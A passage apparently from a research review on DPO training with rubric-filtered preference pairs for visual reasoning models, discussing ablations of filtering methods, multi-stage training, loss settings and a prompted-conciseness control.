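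One experiment used the same starting policy and training recipe with two ways of filtering preference pairs. Filtering by rubric raised the average on three visual reasoning benchmarks from 81.1 to 82.7, while filtering by outcome lowered it to 75.8. The 6.9-point gap can't come from the loss or the learning rate, so it is good evidence that the data matter. It doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, though, because the rubric also determines which pairs are kept.

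The drop with outcome-based filtering is surprising, because this filter presumably checks whether the final answer is correct, which is close to what the benchmarks measure. If so, labels based on a benchmark's own standard don't always give the highest score, and the code control in the table above is only a rough upper limit. A response can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and training would then reinforce the bad reasoning too.

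The researchers also kept the rubrics the same and varied the training procedure, using their own broader benchmark. All the trained policies in this table learned to give concise answers.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.5 |
| Untrained, with a prompt asking for concise answers | 52.4 |
| Full procedure, with three stages of DPO | 61.0 |
| One stage instead of three | 59.3 |
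| No separate requirements for essential criteria | 58.4 |
| No limit on how often a response appears in pairs | 59.3 |
| Random score gap above the minimum | 60.8 |
| Smallest score gap above the minimum | 60.0 |

Replacing three stages with one lowers the score by 1.7 points, slightly more than the full procedure's gain over the untrained model. The three-stage procedure splits one dataset into parts and updates the reference model between stages, so the improvement doesn't come from a larger dataset. Removing the limit on repeated responses lowers the score by about the same amount. Choosing pairs with the largest gap instead of choosing them at random adds only 0.3 points, which could easily be noise.

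The loss settings also affected the results. Yu and colleagues got their best results with $\beta = 0.5$, while the text-based rubric papers used 0.1. In their experiments, the likelihood term usually made results worse, but it helped with counting tasks, where the untrained model tended to give the answer before counting. Whether the term helps with text-based instruction following therefore needs to be tested separately.

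Ordinary DPO learned slowly when trained on another model family's responses. Of the methods compared, fine-tuning on the chosen responses first, then using the fine-tuned model as the reference, gave the lowest final loss and most accurately ranked the chosen response above the rejected one in the training pairs. This supports the idea that DPO works better on text the policy is likely to write, but a lower training loss doesn't guarantee a better policy.

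The prompted policy in the table is a control: the untrained model, asked to be concise. The prompt lowered the model's score by 7.1 points. The trained policy scored 8.7 points above the prompted model but only 1.5 above the untrained model without the prompt. The two comparisons differ most clearly on knowledge questions, where the trained policy scored 10.3 points above the prompted model and 0.7 below the unprompted one.

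The larger figure is the relevant one for a developer who needs short answers, because training recovered the performance lost because of the prompt. The smaller figure is a better estimate of how much the model's abilities improved.

A researcher could run a similar control for instruction following by prompting the untrained policy to list the user's requirements and check its draft against them before answering. If the prompted policy matched the trained policy's score, DPO would mainly have taught the model to use an ability it already had. The prompt shouldn't include the rubric, because a rubric can contain requirements that the user never stated.
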